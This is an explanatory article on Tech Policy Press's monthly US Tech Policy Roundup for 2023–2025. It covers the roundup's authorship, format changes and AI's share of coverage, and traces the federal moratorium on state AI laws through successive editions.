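# Tech Policy Press's Monthly US Tech Policy Roundup, 2023–2025

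## What the roundup is, who writes it and how an edition is built

The US Tech Policy Roundup is a monthly digest of US technology policy published by Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit online publication. Staff of Freedman Consulting, a strategy firm in Washington, write most of it. Each edition covers what Congress, the White House, federal agencies, the courts, the states and the big technology companies did that month, and how interested groups reacted. AI was one subject among several in early 2023 and filled far more of the space by 2025, so a run of back editions is a rough monthly record of US AI policy in those years. Historians should use that record with some care, because the writers have clients, the layout changed several times, and the same event can get three paragraphs or half a sentence depending on where in the edition it appears.

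### The publisher and the writers

Tech Policy Press' *About Us* describes the organization as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit incorporated in Texas under the name of an earlier venture, Protego Press. Its founders, Justin Hendrix and Bryan Jones, supplied most of the first money, and individuals made small donations. Hendrix is now chief executive and editor, and Jones chairs the board. The MacArthur Foundation's grant page, *Tech Policy Press*, gives 2020 as the founding year. The Knight Foundation and the Omidyar Network gave grants in 2022, Reset.tech in 2023, and MacArthur, Ford and others in 2024. MacArthur made a two-year grant of $300,000 in 2024 and a three-year grant of $600,000 in 2026, the second of which explicitly mentions the publication's growing work on AI. Tech Policy Press says that it makes editorial decisions independently of donors and that opinions belong to the writers who express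 them. Its declared cause is "a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy."

Freedman Consulting's *About Us* lists foundations, nonprofits and public interest coalitions as the firm's clients, and technology policy as one of six fields in which it claims particular expertise. The firm draws up strategies, surveys fields for foundations that want to know who is doing what, and coordinates coalitions and advocacy campaigns. In one case described in its *Our Work*, it talked to dozens of people, including grantees and policymakers, to find out whether three foundations' efforts on a complex issue were succeeding. In 2017 the Ford Foundation gave Freedman $490,000 for a year of research, coordination and "field-building" in internet freedom and public interest technology. A firm doing this work has to know every month which bills moved and who objected to them, and the Roundup looks like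 a public version of that knowledge. Under Tech Policy Press' *Contributor Guidelines*, contributors are currently unpaid, so Freedman presumably pays for its staff's hours.

Since 2022, a line under the byline has disclosed, in nearly the same words, that the Freedman authors "work with leading public interest foundations and nonprofits on technology policy issues." The line names no clients, which matters for judging the choice of items in an edition.

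The Roundup's byline has changed over time. Claire Carey and Alexander Hart, a senior associate and a vice president at Freedman, signed the earliest known edition, *March 2022 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Carey and Hart, 2022). By the end of that year Kennedy Patlan, Rachel Lau and Carly Cramer had taken over, and Lau was still writing in late 2026. In spring 2024 the byline could still be Freedman's alone. In *April 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau and Tolentino (2024) thank an intern at the firm and nobody at the publication. Two months later Ben Lennett, then managing editor of Tech Policy Press, signed as a third author, and a staff writer, Gabby Miller, joined the three of them for *July 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2024). In 2026 Hendrix and an assistant editor, Ashley Faler, appear beside Lau and Shirley Frame of Freedman. From mid-2024 the Roundup is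 best regarded as a joint product, and the byline doesn't show which paragraphs came from the firm and which from the publication.

The March 2022 edition came out on April 1, 2022. Its closing note refers to "this month's roundup" only in passing, so it is unclear whether this was the first edition. The newest as of early December 2026 is *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), published on December 1. Each edition is named for the month it covers and usually appears within a few days of that month's end, sometimes before it. The June 2024 edition came out on June 28, while the November 2026 edition includes a Senate leadership vote held on December 1. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) opens by explaining that the Trump administration lifted export controls on two Anthropic models just as the June edition was being published.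 Readers looking for an event from the first or last days of a month may therefore need to check the adjacent edition as well. Titles dropped the periods in "U.S." during 2023, so a title search may need both spellings.

### The Tracker

The early editions drew on a database that Freedman had built to track efforts to regulate online platforms. Civic Tech Field Guide (2022), a directory of civic technology projects, describes the database as having one tab for national legislation, proposals from public interest groups and major lawsuits, and another for opinion polls. The directory lists it as inactive and last updated on December 23, 2020.

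In the March 2022 edition, Carey and Hart wrote that the firm's tracker now covered AI policy as well as platforms and had a new tab for opportunities to engage with AI policymaking. So Freedman had by then either resumed work on the old database or moved it to a new copy, though the descriptions don't make clear which. By January 2023 the Tracker had its own website, and the authors were calling it a "comprehensive database" of legislation and other proposals and said they based their analysis on it.

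The Tracker lasted eight more months. On September 1, 2023, Patlan, Lau and Tolentino (2023), in *August 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup*, announced that Freedman had stopped maintaining it as of that day. Its contents would stay online until at least the end of the year, under a Creative Commons license that let others build on them, and the monthly editions would continue. The editions of November 2023, June 2024 and July 2025 name no database as their basis. For most of the period from 2023 to 2025, then, readers can consult an edition's text and links but no public dataset behind them.

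Others seem to have built on the Tracker. The Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on safety at internet companies, began the *Technology Policy Tracker* in the summer of 2023 as a joint project with Cambridge Local First, Digital Policy Alert and Tech Policy Press. The organizers merged existing trackers into a first version in early 2024, according to the institute's history of the project. Volunteers could not keep up with new legislation by hand, so the team later switched to an automatic feed from LegiScan, a database of state and federal bills. One tab in the project's spreadsheet has Freedman's name next to the words "US Federal," which suggests that the project used the firm's old records. The two trackers have almost the same name, but the newer one also covers the states and other countries, and its organizers do not present it as the source of the Roundup.

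### The January 2023 edition, part by part

*January 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Lau and Cramer, 2023), published on February 1, 2023, shows the structure of an edition most clearly. It has an introduction, three themed sections, a list of bills and a page of polls. The March 2022 edition has the same parts in the same order.

The four-paragraph introduction gives a sentence or two each to President Biden's op-ed on "Big Tech," a renewed nomination to the Federal Communications Commission, new privacy laws in Virginia and California, fines against Meta in Europe and an antitrust suit against Google. One sentence covers both Sam Altman's visit to lawmakers in Washington, two months after the release of ChatGPT, and the coming testimony of TikTok's chief executive. State and corporate news appears mostly in the introduction, and the roundup often doesn't return to it.

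It closes with the opening of the 118th Congress, which ran from January 2023 to January 2025. Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by the end expires. A sponsor who wants to try again has to reintroduce it under a new number.

A themed section covers one development at length. The three in January 2023 cover a new House subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government, the AI Risk Management Framework, and the briefs in two Supreme Court cases on platforms' liability for what their users post. Each has parts labeled "Summary," "Stakeholder Response" and "What We're Reading."

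According to the summary in the section on the framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, released the document on January 26 after 18 months of work with companies and outside groups. The framework divides AI risk management into four activities (govern, map, measure and manage). The first, which covers an organization's policies and culture, is the core. NIST released a playbook, a video and a roadmap with it. Congress had ordered the work in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST had already published two drafts for review. The date, the legal origin and the earlier drafts are the most useful part of the entry for a historian because they can all be looked up.

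"Stakeholder Response" reports general support from business and civil society, with some complaints that the framework did not go far enough, and cites three people. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called it "a good start" that needed to become much more specific. Alondra Nelson of the White House science office described her office's cooperation with NIST. Frank Lucas, the Republican chair of the House science committee, praised the result. Givens and Nelson were both speaking at NIST's own launch event, and the entry names no business leader. While it is good evidence of what these three said, it is therefore rather thin evidence of how industry received the framework.

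"What We're Reading" lists commentary. In this edition, it includes a *New York Times* essay by Representative Ted Lieu, who wanted a federal agency for AI, and two pieces by Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley. One is a taxonomy of trustworthy AI meant to accompany the framework, and the other is a list of takeaways written for Tech Policy Press.

The bill list follows the themed sections, under the heading "New Legislation and Policy Updates." An entry normally has the bill's title, its number (H.R. for a House bill, S. for a Senate bill), a sponsor with party and state, and a sentence or two on what the bill would do. A listed bill is not necessarily new that month or still pending. Of the seven bills on the list, one had already become law on January 5, and another had no number yet. Three dated from the last days of the 117th Congress and were already dead, as the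 roundup notes. One of those three, the only AI bill on the list, would have confirmed that civil rights laws apply to decisions made by AI systems.

The "Public Opinion Spotlight" at the end collects recent polls, giving the pollster, the sample, the results in percentages and usually the dates. In one survey of 2,202 adults, 64 percent agreed that the major technology companies had too much power. In another, of 2,006 midterm voters, 1 percent called regulating technology companies the most important issue in their vote. Morning Consult ran the second poll with Chamber of Progress, which the edition identifies elsewhere as a trade group. None of the poll questions reported that month concerned AI.

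### How the format changed

The next three years took this plan apart piece by piece. The table compares four editions; the details that matter for using them follow.

| Part | January 2023 | November 2023 | June 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Prose | Bullets on AI, then prose | Bulleted highlights | Prose |
| Themed sections | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Reactions | "Stakeholder Response" | "Stakeholder Response" | "Stakeholder Response" | No label, inside "Summary" |
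| "What We're Reading" | Annotated paragraph | Annotated paragraph | Annotated paragraph | List of titles |
| "Tech TidBits & Bytes" | None | None | 21 entries | 13 entries |
| Bill list | Single list | AI bills, then other bills | Bills that advanced, then new bills | Bills that advanced, then new bills |
| Polls | Yes | Yes, with AI polls apart | None | None |

The roundup adopted bullets gradually. *December 2022 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Lau and Cramer, 2023) used them to look back over the year, and *November 2023 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan and Lau, 2023) opened with seven on AI before covering other topics. The first was about draft guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on how federal agencies should govern their own use of AI. The draft was open for public comment until December 5. Once final, such guidance becomes an OMB memorandum instructing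 the agencies. A request for comment or information invites anyone interested to send an agency their views, often before it writes or settles a rule. The request does not commit the agency to anything, and a roundup entry about one records an early stage of the process.

By June 2024 the highlights were down to three. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2024), in *June 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup*, led with a Supreme Court ruling on the government's contacts with social media companies, then a failed privacy bill, then AI. The privacy bill failed at the markup, the committee meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. In early 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee had marked up two competition bills aimed at the large platforms and sent both on. The American Privacy Rights Act did not get that far, because the House Energy and Commerce Committee canceled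 the session. (The edition dates the session to June 27 in one place and July 27 in another. It was published on June 28, so June must be right.)

The main addition is "Tech TidBits & Bytes," a set of short updates grouped under the executive branch, Congress, civil society, industry and the courts. Tech Policy Press' *February 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2024) introduced it as a way to cover more ground. The June 2024 edition also had a heading for international governance, and its entries ranged from a Treasury request for information on AI in finance to the hiring of ten AI specialists at the Department of Homeland Security. These editions are easier to search because much of what the old introduction had mentioned in passing now had a fixed place.

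The label "tidbit" understates the importance of some items. *July 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) has two themed sections, on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and its retreat from digital diplomacy. The Senate's 99–1 vote to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill was one of the larger events in AI policy that year, but it appears as a bullet under "In Congress," where a reader who skims only the headed sections will miss it.

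The Roundup stopped including polls at some point between the end of 2023 and June 2024. Its poll coverage had grown long by then, and the November 2023 edition reports the same Pew survey on news habits twice. The polls were the Roundup's only regular evidence about public attitudes, so anyone tracing opinion on AI after that point has to go to the pollsters.

Two other, less visible changes make the roundup less useful as a guide to other sources. In January 2023 "What We're Reading" covered the press, from *The Verge* to *The Wall Street Journal*, and explained what each piece was about. The July 2025 section on digital diplomacy only lists three articles, all from Tech Policy Press. In 2023 the roundup mostly described bills in its own words, but by July 2025 nearly every summary is a quotation, often in the language of advocacy, such as the statement that one bill would "protect consumers'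 data rights and hold Big Tech companies accountable." Readers can still use the entries to find the bills, but the summaries are a less reliable guide to what the bills provide.

The lists did become better at showing bills' progress. They now separate bills that advanced from those just introduced, and entries may include a companion bill, a matching text in the other chamber that lets the House and Senate work on the same proposal at once. For instance, the July 2025 roundup lists the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act as H.R. 4801, with S. 2528 as its companion. The roundup has no list for executive orders, which are directives from the president to federal agencies that need no vote in Congress. Trump signed three on AI that July, on "ideologically biased" AI tools in government, permits for AI infrastructure and exports of American AI systems. They appear in the introduction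 and again in the section on the Action Plan.

The July 2025 layout largely held into the following year. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) has only one themed section, on the Pentagon's AI contracts and a postponed executive order on the review of new models, and 23 tidbits, many as long as a paragraph. Nine of the 23 are about the courts, and the White House has its own heading, separate from the agencies. By November 2026, the opening themed section, on chip exports to China, had lost even its "Summary" label and read like an ordinary news analysis.

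## How to measure AI's share of the roundup

Three measures give a fair idea of AI's share of an edition. The section share is the fraction of themed sections that are mainly about AI. Placement is whether an AI section comes first. The bill share is the fraction of entries in the bill list that name AI. A reader can work out all three from the edition alone, but two readers will get different results unless they first agree on some conventions.

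### Conventions and borderline cases

Bare lists don't count as themed sections, even when they have their own heading. *February 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Lau and Cramer, 2023) has three short items under "Other AI News," and *May 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Lau and Cramer, 2023) has four open requests for public comment under "Federal Agencies Seek Input on AI." Counting these lists would change AI's share from 1 of 3 sections to 2 of 4 in both months. Counting by headings alone can also mislead, since one of the four requests in the May list is about data brokers and another is about a new directorate at the National Science Foundation.

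In the bill list, an entry counts if its title or summary contains "AI," "artificial intelligence" or the name of a type of AI, such as "large language model." A House bill and its Senate companion count once if they share an entry. If one bullet names several different bills, each counts. A bill listed twice in an edition counts twice, because the count is meant to measure space in the list, not the output of Congress.

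"Algorithm" is the hardest word to classify. Carey and Hart's March 2022 edition covered algorithmic bias in home valuation, and a program that estimates house prices can be a machine-learning system or a fairly simple formula. A themed section on this subject should count as AI because it concerns discrimination by automated judgments, which was also a main concern of AI policy at the time. A bill entry that mentions only an algorithm should not count, because one or two sentences rarely show what kind of system the sponsor has in mind. Sections on the Supreme Court case *Gonzalez v. Google* should not count either. The case involved YouTube's recommendation algorithms, but the issue before the court was the platform's legal liability.

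The word test is easy to repeat but sometimes gives silly results. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill against publishing intimate images without consent, counts in June 2024 because Lau and colleagues quote a summary that mentions "AI-generated" images. In July 2024 it appears twice, with summaries that don't mention AI, so neither entry counts. Such cases are worth noting next to the totals. Including bills on deepfakes and algorithms, and those that Lau and colleagues call AI-related, would raise the July 2024 count from 13 to about 20 of 27.

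### The first half of 2023

In January 2023, Patlan and colleagues put their section on NIST's AI risk framework second, after one on a new House subcommittee. AI was also second in February, after the State of the Union address, and in *March 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Lau and Cramer, 2023), after the push to ban TikTok. It came first in *April 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Lau and Cramer, 2023), in May, and in *June 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Kennedy and Lau, 2023).

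| Edition | Section share | Place of the AI section | AI opens the introduction | Bill share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1 of 3 | Second | No | 1 of 7 |
| February 2023 | 1 of 3 | Second | No | 0 of 10 |
| March 2023 | 1 of 4 | Second | No | 0 of 10 |
| April 2023 | 1 of 3 | First | Yes | 0 of 4 |
| May 2023 | 1 of 3 | First | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| June 2023 | 1 of 2 | First | Yes | 3 of 4 |

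AI had exactly one section in every edition, so the section share seems to double between March and June only because the number of other sections fell. The share also doesn't measure how much each section covers. June's AI section includes a Senate plan for AI legislation, a letter to the White House from more than 60 organizations and the first report of the National AI Advisory Committee, any of which could have had its own section.

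Placement is a better guide to what the authors thought important, and it changed clearly in April, when AI became the subject of both the opening of the introduction and the first themed section.

AI appears later in the bill lists. None of the 24 entries from February to April mentions AI, and the January entry is for a bill that had already lapsed. Five of the ten entries in May and June mention it. The delay makes sense because agencies could issue statements in April under existing laws, while members of Congress who became interested in AI that spring needed time to draft bills. May's entries include a disclosure rule for political ads made with generative AI, and June's include a bill to deny generative AI the legal immunity that platforms have under Section 230.

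But the jump comes partly from the layout. The roundup often leaves a bill off its list if a themed section has already discussed it. This removed five bills on children's safety and platform liability in May, and two on news publishers and competition in June. With those bills added back, AI's share would fall from 2 of 6 to 2 of 11 in May, and from 3 of 4 to 3 of 6 in June. Both shares are still well above zero, so AI's share still rose, but it would be very misleading to say that AI made up three quarters of June's bills.

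The roundup's polls, which none of the three measures covers, turned to AI earlier. In February the roundup included a Monmouth University survey of 805 adults, in which 60 percent had heard of ChatGPT and 55 percent favored a federal agency for AI. Polls on AI then appeared in each edition through July.

### June and July, 2022 to 2025

Comparing the same two months each year reduces the effect of the congressional calendar. The first pair, *June 2022 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Shah and Kennedy, 2022) and *July 2022 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Shah and Kennedy, 2022), predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The later pairs include *July 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Lau and Tolentino, 2023) and *June 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). The last column shows how many of the "Tech TidBits & Bytes" name AI, a kind of AI or an AI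 company.

| Edition | Section share | Place of the AI section | AI opens the introduction | Bill share | Tidbits on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 1 of 4 | Fourth | No | 0 of 4 | None printed |
| July 2022 | 0 of 4 | No section | No | 0 of 2 | None printed |
| June 2023 | 1 of 2 | First | Yes | 3 of 4 | None printed |
| July 2023 | 1 of 3 | First | No | 6 of 18 | None printed |
| June 2024 | 0 of 2 | No section | No | 10 of 12 | 14 of 21 |
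| July 2024 | 0 of 2 | No section | No | 13 of 27 | 12 of 21 |
| June 2025 | 1 of 3 | Second | Yes | 2 of 13 | 6 of 11 |
| July 2025 | 1 of 2 | First | Yes | 6 of 10 | 9 of 13 |

The numbers are small, so it helps to add each pair together. AI had 1 of 8 themed sections in mid-2022, 2 of 5 in 2023, none of 4 in 2024 and 2 of 5 in 2025. Its share of the listed bills over the same periods was 0 of 6, 9 of 22, 23 of 39 and 8 of 23. The two measures moved in opposite directions in 2024, when AI had no themed sections but accounted for more than half of the listed bills.

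The 2024 sections were about two sets of Supreme Court rulings, a failed privacy bill and children's safety online. The court usually issues its big decisions around late June, and in three of the four years the June edition opens with the effects of one. AI's share would probably be larger in a comparison of, say, October editions. In June 2025, for example, the introduction begins with the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but the first themed section is about age checks on adult websites.

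Single events can also swing the bill share. Seven of the 13 AI entries in July 2024 come from one session of the Senate Commerce Committee on July 31. The apparent fall in AI's share in 2025 depends on which bills one counts. None of the ten bills listed as making progress in 2025 names AI, compared with 11 of 15 in 2024. Among newly introduced bills, AI's share rose from 12 of 24 to 8 of 13. The June 2025 roundup also lists its seven advancing bills without summaries, so the count would miss an AI provision in a bill whose title doesn't mention AI.

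The format changes rule out some comparisons. The tidbits have no counterpart in 2022 or 2023, so adding them to the later totals would create an artificial increase. Three of the six for June 2025 count as AI items only because they concern OpenAI, Scale AI or large language models. The section share also becomes cruder as the number of sections falls, since a single AI section makes up a quarter of the total in June 2022 and half in July 2025. With the Tracker gone, it is unclear whether the later lists draw on the same pool of bills.

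### What the AI sections were about

The only AI section in mid-2022 covered a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law. Congress had asked the agency whether AI could help find and remove harmful material online. The FTC advised against relying on AI because such tools are inaccurate, tend to discriminate and encourage companies to collect more personal data. The commissioners voted 4–1 to send the report to Congress.

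Agency statements were still the main subject in spring 2023. In March, the FTC warned about fraud with cloned voices. In April, it joined the Justice Department, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in declaring that "existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems." The EEOC published a document in May on how the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to software that screens job applicants. These documents explained how officials interpreted the law but did not change it.

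Sam Altman's Senate testimony was the best-known event of that spring, but it barely affects the count, and anyone who read only the summaries would miss it. Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, and encouraged lawmakers to create an agency to regulate emerging technologies. Patlan and colleagues open the May introduction with the hearing and include a photograph of it. But the summary in their AI section covers only federal agencies, and the section mentions Altman only in its reading list, in connection with a Brookings commentator who thought the hearing showed the need for stricter rules.

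The roundup gives more space to Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the Senate. The April edition reports that he was circulating a broad framework with four "guardrails," which would require developers to disclose their data sources, among other things. On June 21 he announced the SAFE Innovation Framework, a set of aims for future laws. It covered national security, workers' economic security, bias and misinformation, copyright, democratic values, explainable systems and support for innovation. He also planned "AI Insight Forums," where experts would brief senators before they wrote bills. By July the plan had grown to nine forums, on subjects from copyright and the workforce to elections and existential risk, and Schumer admitted that Congress was still far from bipartisan agreement. Three AI sections in four months were therefore partly about preparations for legislation.

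In July 2023, seven AI companies also made voluntary safety commitments, including outside testing before release and ways to mark AI-generated content. In their July 2025 section on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Lau and colleagues describe more than 90 federal actions, many of them meant to remove environmental and other rules that might slow the industry. Infrastructure was one of the plan's three pillars, and the same edition reports that the Department of Energy had chosen four federal sites for data centers and power generation. AI sections in 2023 were usually about how to restrain the technology, while the July 2025 one is largely about how to build more of it, but all three measures treat these sections the same. The subject then changed again, and *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) opens with "an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight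 over frontier AI."

### More AI policy, or more interest in it?

Any of these counts could rise because the government did more about AI, because the writers chose to cover it more, or because people began to call older subjects "AI." *2023 US Tech Policy Year in Review* (Hart, Lau and Patlan, 2023) agrees with the placement measure, listing AI first among five issues and calling it "the number one hot topic of tech policy." But Lau and Patlan also wrote most of the monthly editions, so the agreement mainly shows that they were consistent.

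The review's list of highlights is more useful. Seven of the ten are actions by the White House or federal agencies, including the October executive order and the draft OMB guidance that followed. Only two are about Congress: Schumer's campaign, whose forums ran from September to December, and some AI provisions in the annual defense bill. The tenth is the companies' pledge, which the review dates to June, although it appears in the roundup's July edition, not the June one. The review adds that few bills focused on AI passed. So a growing share of bills in 2023 is evidence of what was proposed, while most of what the government did on AI that year came from the executive branch.

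The Integrity Institute's tracker project comes closer to an independent check. It found that child safety and AI received the most federal legislative attention in 2023, which fits the counts above, including the children's bills that the May list left out. In the states, privacy and online safety received the most attention. But the project seems to have drawn on Freedman's old records, so some of the agreement may come from shared data.

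Anna Lenhart of George Washington University, a former congressional staff member, gives reason to suspect some relabeling. She began tracking bills relevant to generative AI in April 2023. In an article excerpted by the university's Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics, she recalls news reports from early that year that Congress was behind on AI, when it already had dozens of relevant proposals, some from the previous Congress. Many of those proposals would fail a test that looks for mentions of AI. The privacy bill in the June 2022 list, for instance, provided for audits of algorithms but counts as zero here. By August, in *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (Lenhart, 2023), she described the major recent shift as a change in framing toward "near-term risks" and "existential risks."

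The rise in AI policy in 2023 was almost certainly real and not just relabeling, even if the counts exaggerate its speed. The June and July 2023 lists include bills to set up a national AI commission, a shared research resource and a council of chief AI officers. These bills were specifically about AI, and readers can look them up by number. The absence of AI sections in mid-2024, however, reflects a choice by the authors, because their bill lists and tidbits for those months include many AI items.

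A reader can get a firmer answer by searching Congress's public database for all bills introduced in a given month that mention artificial intelligence and comparing the total with the number in the Roundup. If both numbers rise, the Roundup's increase probably reflects more activity in Congress. If only the Roundup's number rises, the Roundup was including a larger share of the AI bills introduced.

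## How to follow one policy through successive editions

To trace one policy, a reader has to look for it in every edition, including those where it doesn't appear. A bill can fill a themed section one month, shrink to a single line two months later and then drop out, and only some entries refer back to earlier ones. The procedure is simple but takes patience:

1. Start from an event whose month is known and open the edition for that month. If the event fell within a few days of the month's end, open the next edition too.
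2. Write down the number of the bill, memorandum or executive order, along with the words the authors use for the policy. A bill number is good for only one Congress, and some entries give no number at all.
3. Search each later edition in full, from the photo captions to the bill list, and note where the policy appears.
4. Keep a row for every month with no entry.
5. Check each date and vote in the official record. Congress's public database has the text and history of bills, the House Clerk and the Senate publish roll-call votes, and the Federal Register prints executive orders and agency notices.

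The exact date of a policy event is sometimes only in the caption of the photograph at the top of an edition. This was the case when President Biden signed his main AI order on October 30, 2023, when President Trump announced his AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, and when Trump signed an order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. In the articles, the dates are given only as "at the end of the month," "this month" and "in December."

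### In Congress: the moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed H.R. 1, the "Big Beautiful Bill," a budget bill that included a provision on AI. *May 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) covered the provision in its first themed section. For ten years, it would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The bill defined an automated decision system so broadly that some experts thought it could cover "any meaningful use of a computer." It exempted state laws with criminal penalties and, at least on paper, laws that apply to everyone. Lau and colleagues expected years of litigation over the rest.

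The House vote was 215–214. The entry doesn't give the day, so a reader needs to look it up in the House Clerk's record. H.R. 1 is also absent from the bill lists for May, June and July, so anyone who searched only those lists would miss the moratorium.

The entry does show who supported and opposed the ban at the start. House Republicans, industry groups and the R Street Institute, a think tank, said a "patchwork" of state laws would hold back American AI companies. Democrats, state lawmakers, state attorneys general and groups including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the ban would leave people exposed to deepfakes and discrimination by algorithms.

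By June, Republicans had changed the provision to comply with Senate procedure. They were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, but the Byrd Rule excludes provisions with no real bearing on the budget from such bills. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states money to extend internet service. A state that took the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. After Cruz narrowed the condition to a new $500 million allocation, the Senate Parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its rules, let the provision proceed.

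The senators then argued about how much money was at stake. Democrats said the wording let the Commerce Department apply the condition to all $42.5 billion of BEAD funds. Stephanie Weiner, a former chief counsel at the agency that runs BEAD, agreed that a state could lose money it had already been promised. The Parliamentarian reviewed and approved the text again. Meanwhile, 260 state legislators signed a letter against the moratorium, and so did 17 Republican governors. Over the last weekend of June, a further change cut the ban to five years and exempted some kinds of law. Early on Tuesday, July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn and Maria Cantwell that removed the moratorium.

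The June edition came out that day and reports the result of the vote in the last sentence of the themed section. The introduction also mentions the removal. The heading, "The AI moratorium progressed in the Senate, but later removed from budget bill," looks like a last-minute edit. The cut-off for adding news must have come within hours of the vote, which left no time to collect reactions. Those are in the July edition, where Lau and colleagues report the vote again in a short item. They add that Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would consider a two-year moratorium and that Cruz planned to return to the issue in a separate bill.

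So a reader who dates events by the title of the edition would put the vote in June, and one who counts entries would count it twice. Lau and colleagues report that the moratorium was cut to five years, but shortly afterward they describe the removed provision as a ten-year moratorium. The text of the amendment would show what the Senate struck. Neither edition names the one senator who voted to keep the provision or mentions that Cruz voted against it. *Ted Cruz AI Moratorium Reboot, Whistleblowers Testify About Meta Cover-Up*, a newsletter from the Tech Oversight Project, which opposed the moratorium, reports Cruz's vote, which can be checked against the Senate's roll call.

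The moratorium was now out of the bill, but the idea persisted in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Under the plan, agencies were to "consider a state's AI regulatory climate when making funding decisions" about AI programs, and the Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state AI rules interfered with its authority. The plan also called for faster adoption of AI in government, especially at the Defense Department. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* gives the same date for the plan as the Roundup's caption.

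Anthropic, Palantir, xAI and IBM all praised the plan. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology said it contained "actively detrimental provisions." Cody Venzke of the ACLU objected that the administration was trying to limit state laws just after the Senate had overwhelmingly refused to. A reader who saw only the July bullet on the vote would miss that the White House was taking up the question by other means, which the themed section in the same edition covers.

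From here the Action Plan can be followed separately. The first themed section of *August 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) covered federal purchases of AI. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, had added products from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to its purchasing schedule and opened a platform where agencies could test models before buying. OpenAI offered its tools for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic charged $1 a year for all three branches of government. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted the expansion paused until there were enforceable safeguards. The edition had only one line on the moratorium, which reported that Cruz intended to revive it.

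In September 2025, the successor to the moratorium was H.R. 5388, Representative Michael Baumgartner's bill for a five-year moratorium on most state and local AI rules. *September 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) mentions it only in the introduction and the bill list, so a reader could easily follow the wrong bill. The first themed section is about Cruz's SANDBOX Act (S. 2750), which would let AI companies apply for two-year exemptions from federal rules. The Tech Oversight Project called that bill a "redux" of the moratorium, but as Lau and colleagues describe it, it was about federal rules, not state laws, so it should be traced separately.

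*October 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) has nothing on the federal moratorium. The House was in recess and much of the government had shut down, so the lead section is about California. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed several AI laws, including SB 53, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. In a table that tracks the moratorium by edition, October's blank row is worth keeping because a large state was adding the kind of law the moratorium was meant to block while Congress was mostly away. The blank row doesn't prove that nobody in Washington was working on the issue.

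*November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Trump asked Congress to put a moratorium in the annual defense bill, and that his administration drafted an order telling the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Josh Hawley, both Republicans, opposed the moratorium, while Cruz supported a single national standard. This is all in one item among the short updates. The lead section that month covers the AI industry's political spending, including a $10 million advertising campaign for one federal rule in place of state laws.

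Trump signed the order in December, and *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) lists it first. The roundup doesn't give the order's number, which is 14365 according to a summary by the law firm Gentry Locke, *Executive Order Targeting State AI Regulation Shakes Up State Enforcement*. The order directed several agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to write a policy restricting some BEAD money for states with such laws. This revived, without a vote in Congress, the condition on broadband funding that Cruz had tried in June.

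In the same edition, Lau and colleagues describe the AI provisions of the defense bill Congress passed that month, but they never directly report that the bill left out the moratorium. Readers can infer this only from the quotations about the executive order, in which Venzke and Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology both say that Congress had now rejected the idea twice. Because only Congress can override state law, as Loeb & Loeb explain in *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2025), federal limits on state AI laws rested on lawsuits and funding conditions at the end of 2025. Any change since then should appear in the 2026 editions.

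| Date | Event | Edition and place |
|---|---|---|
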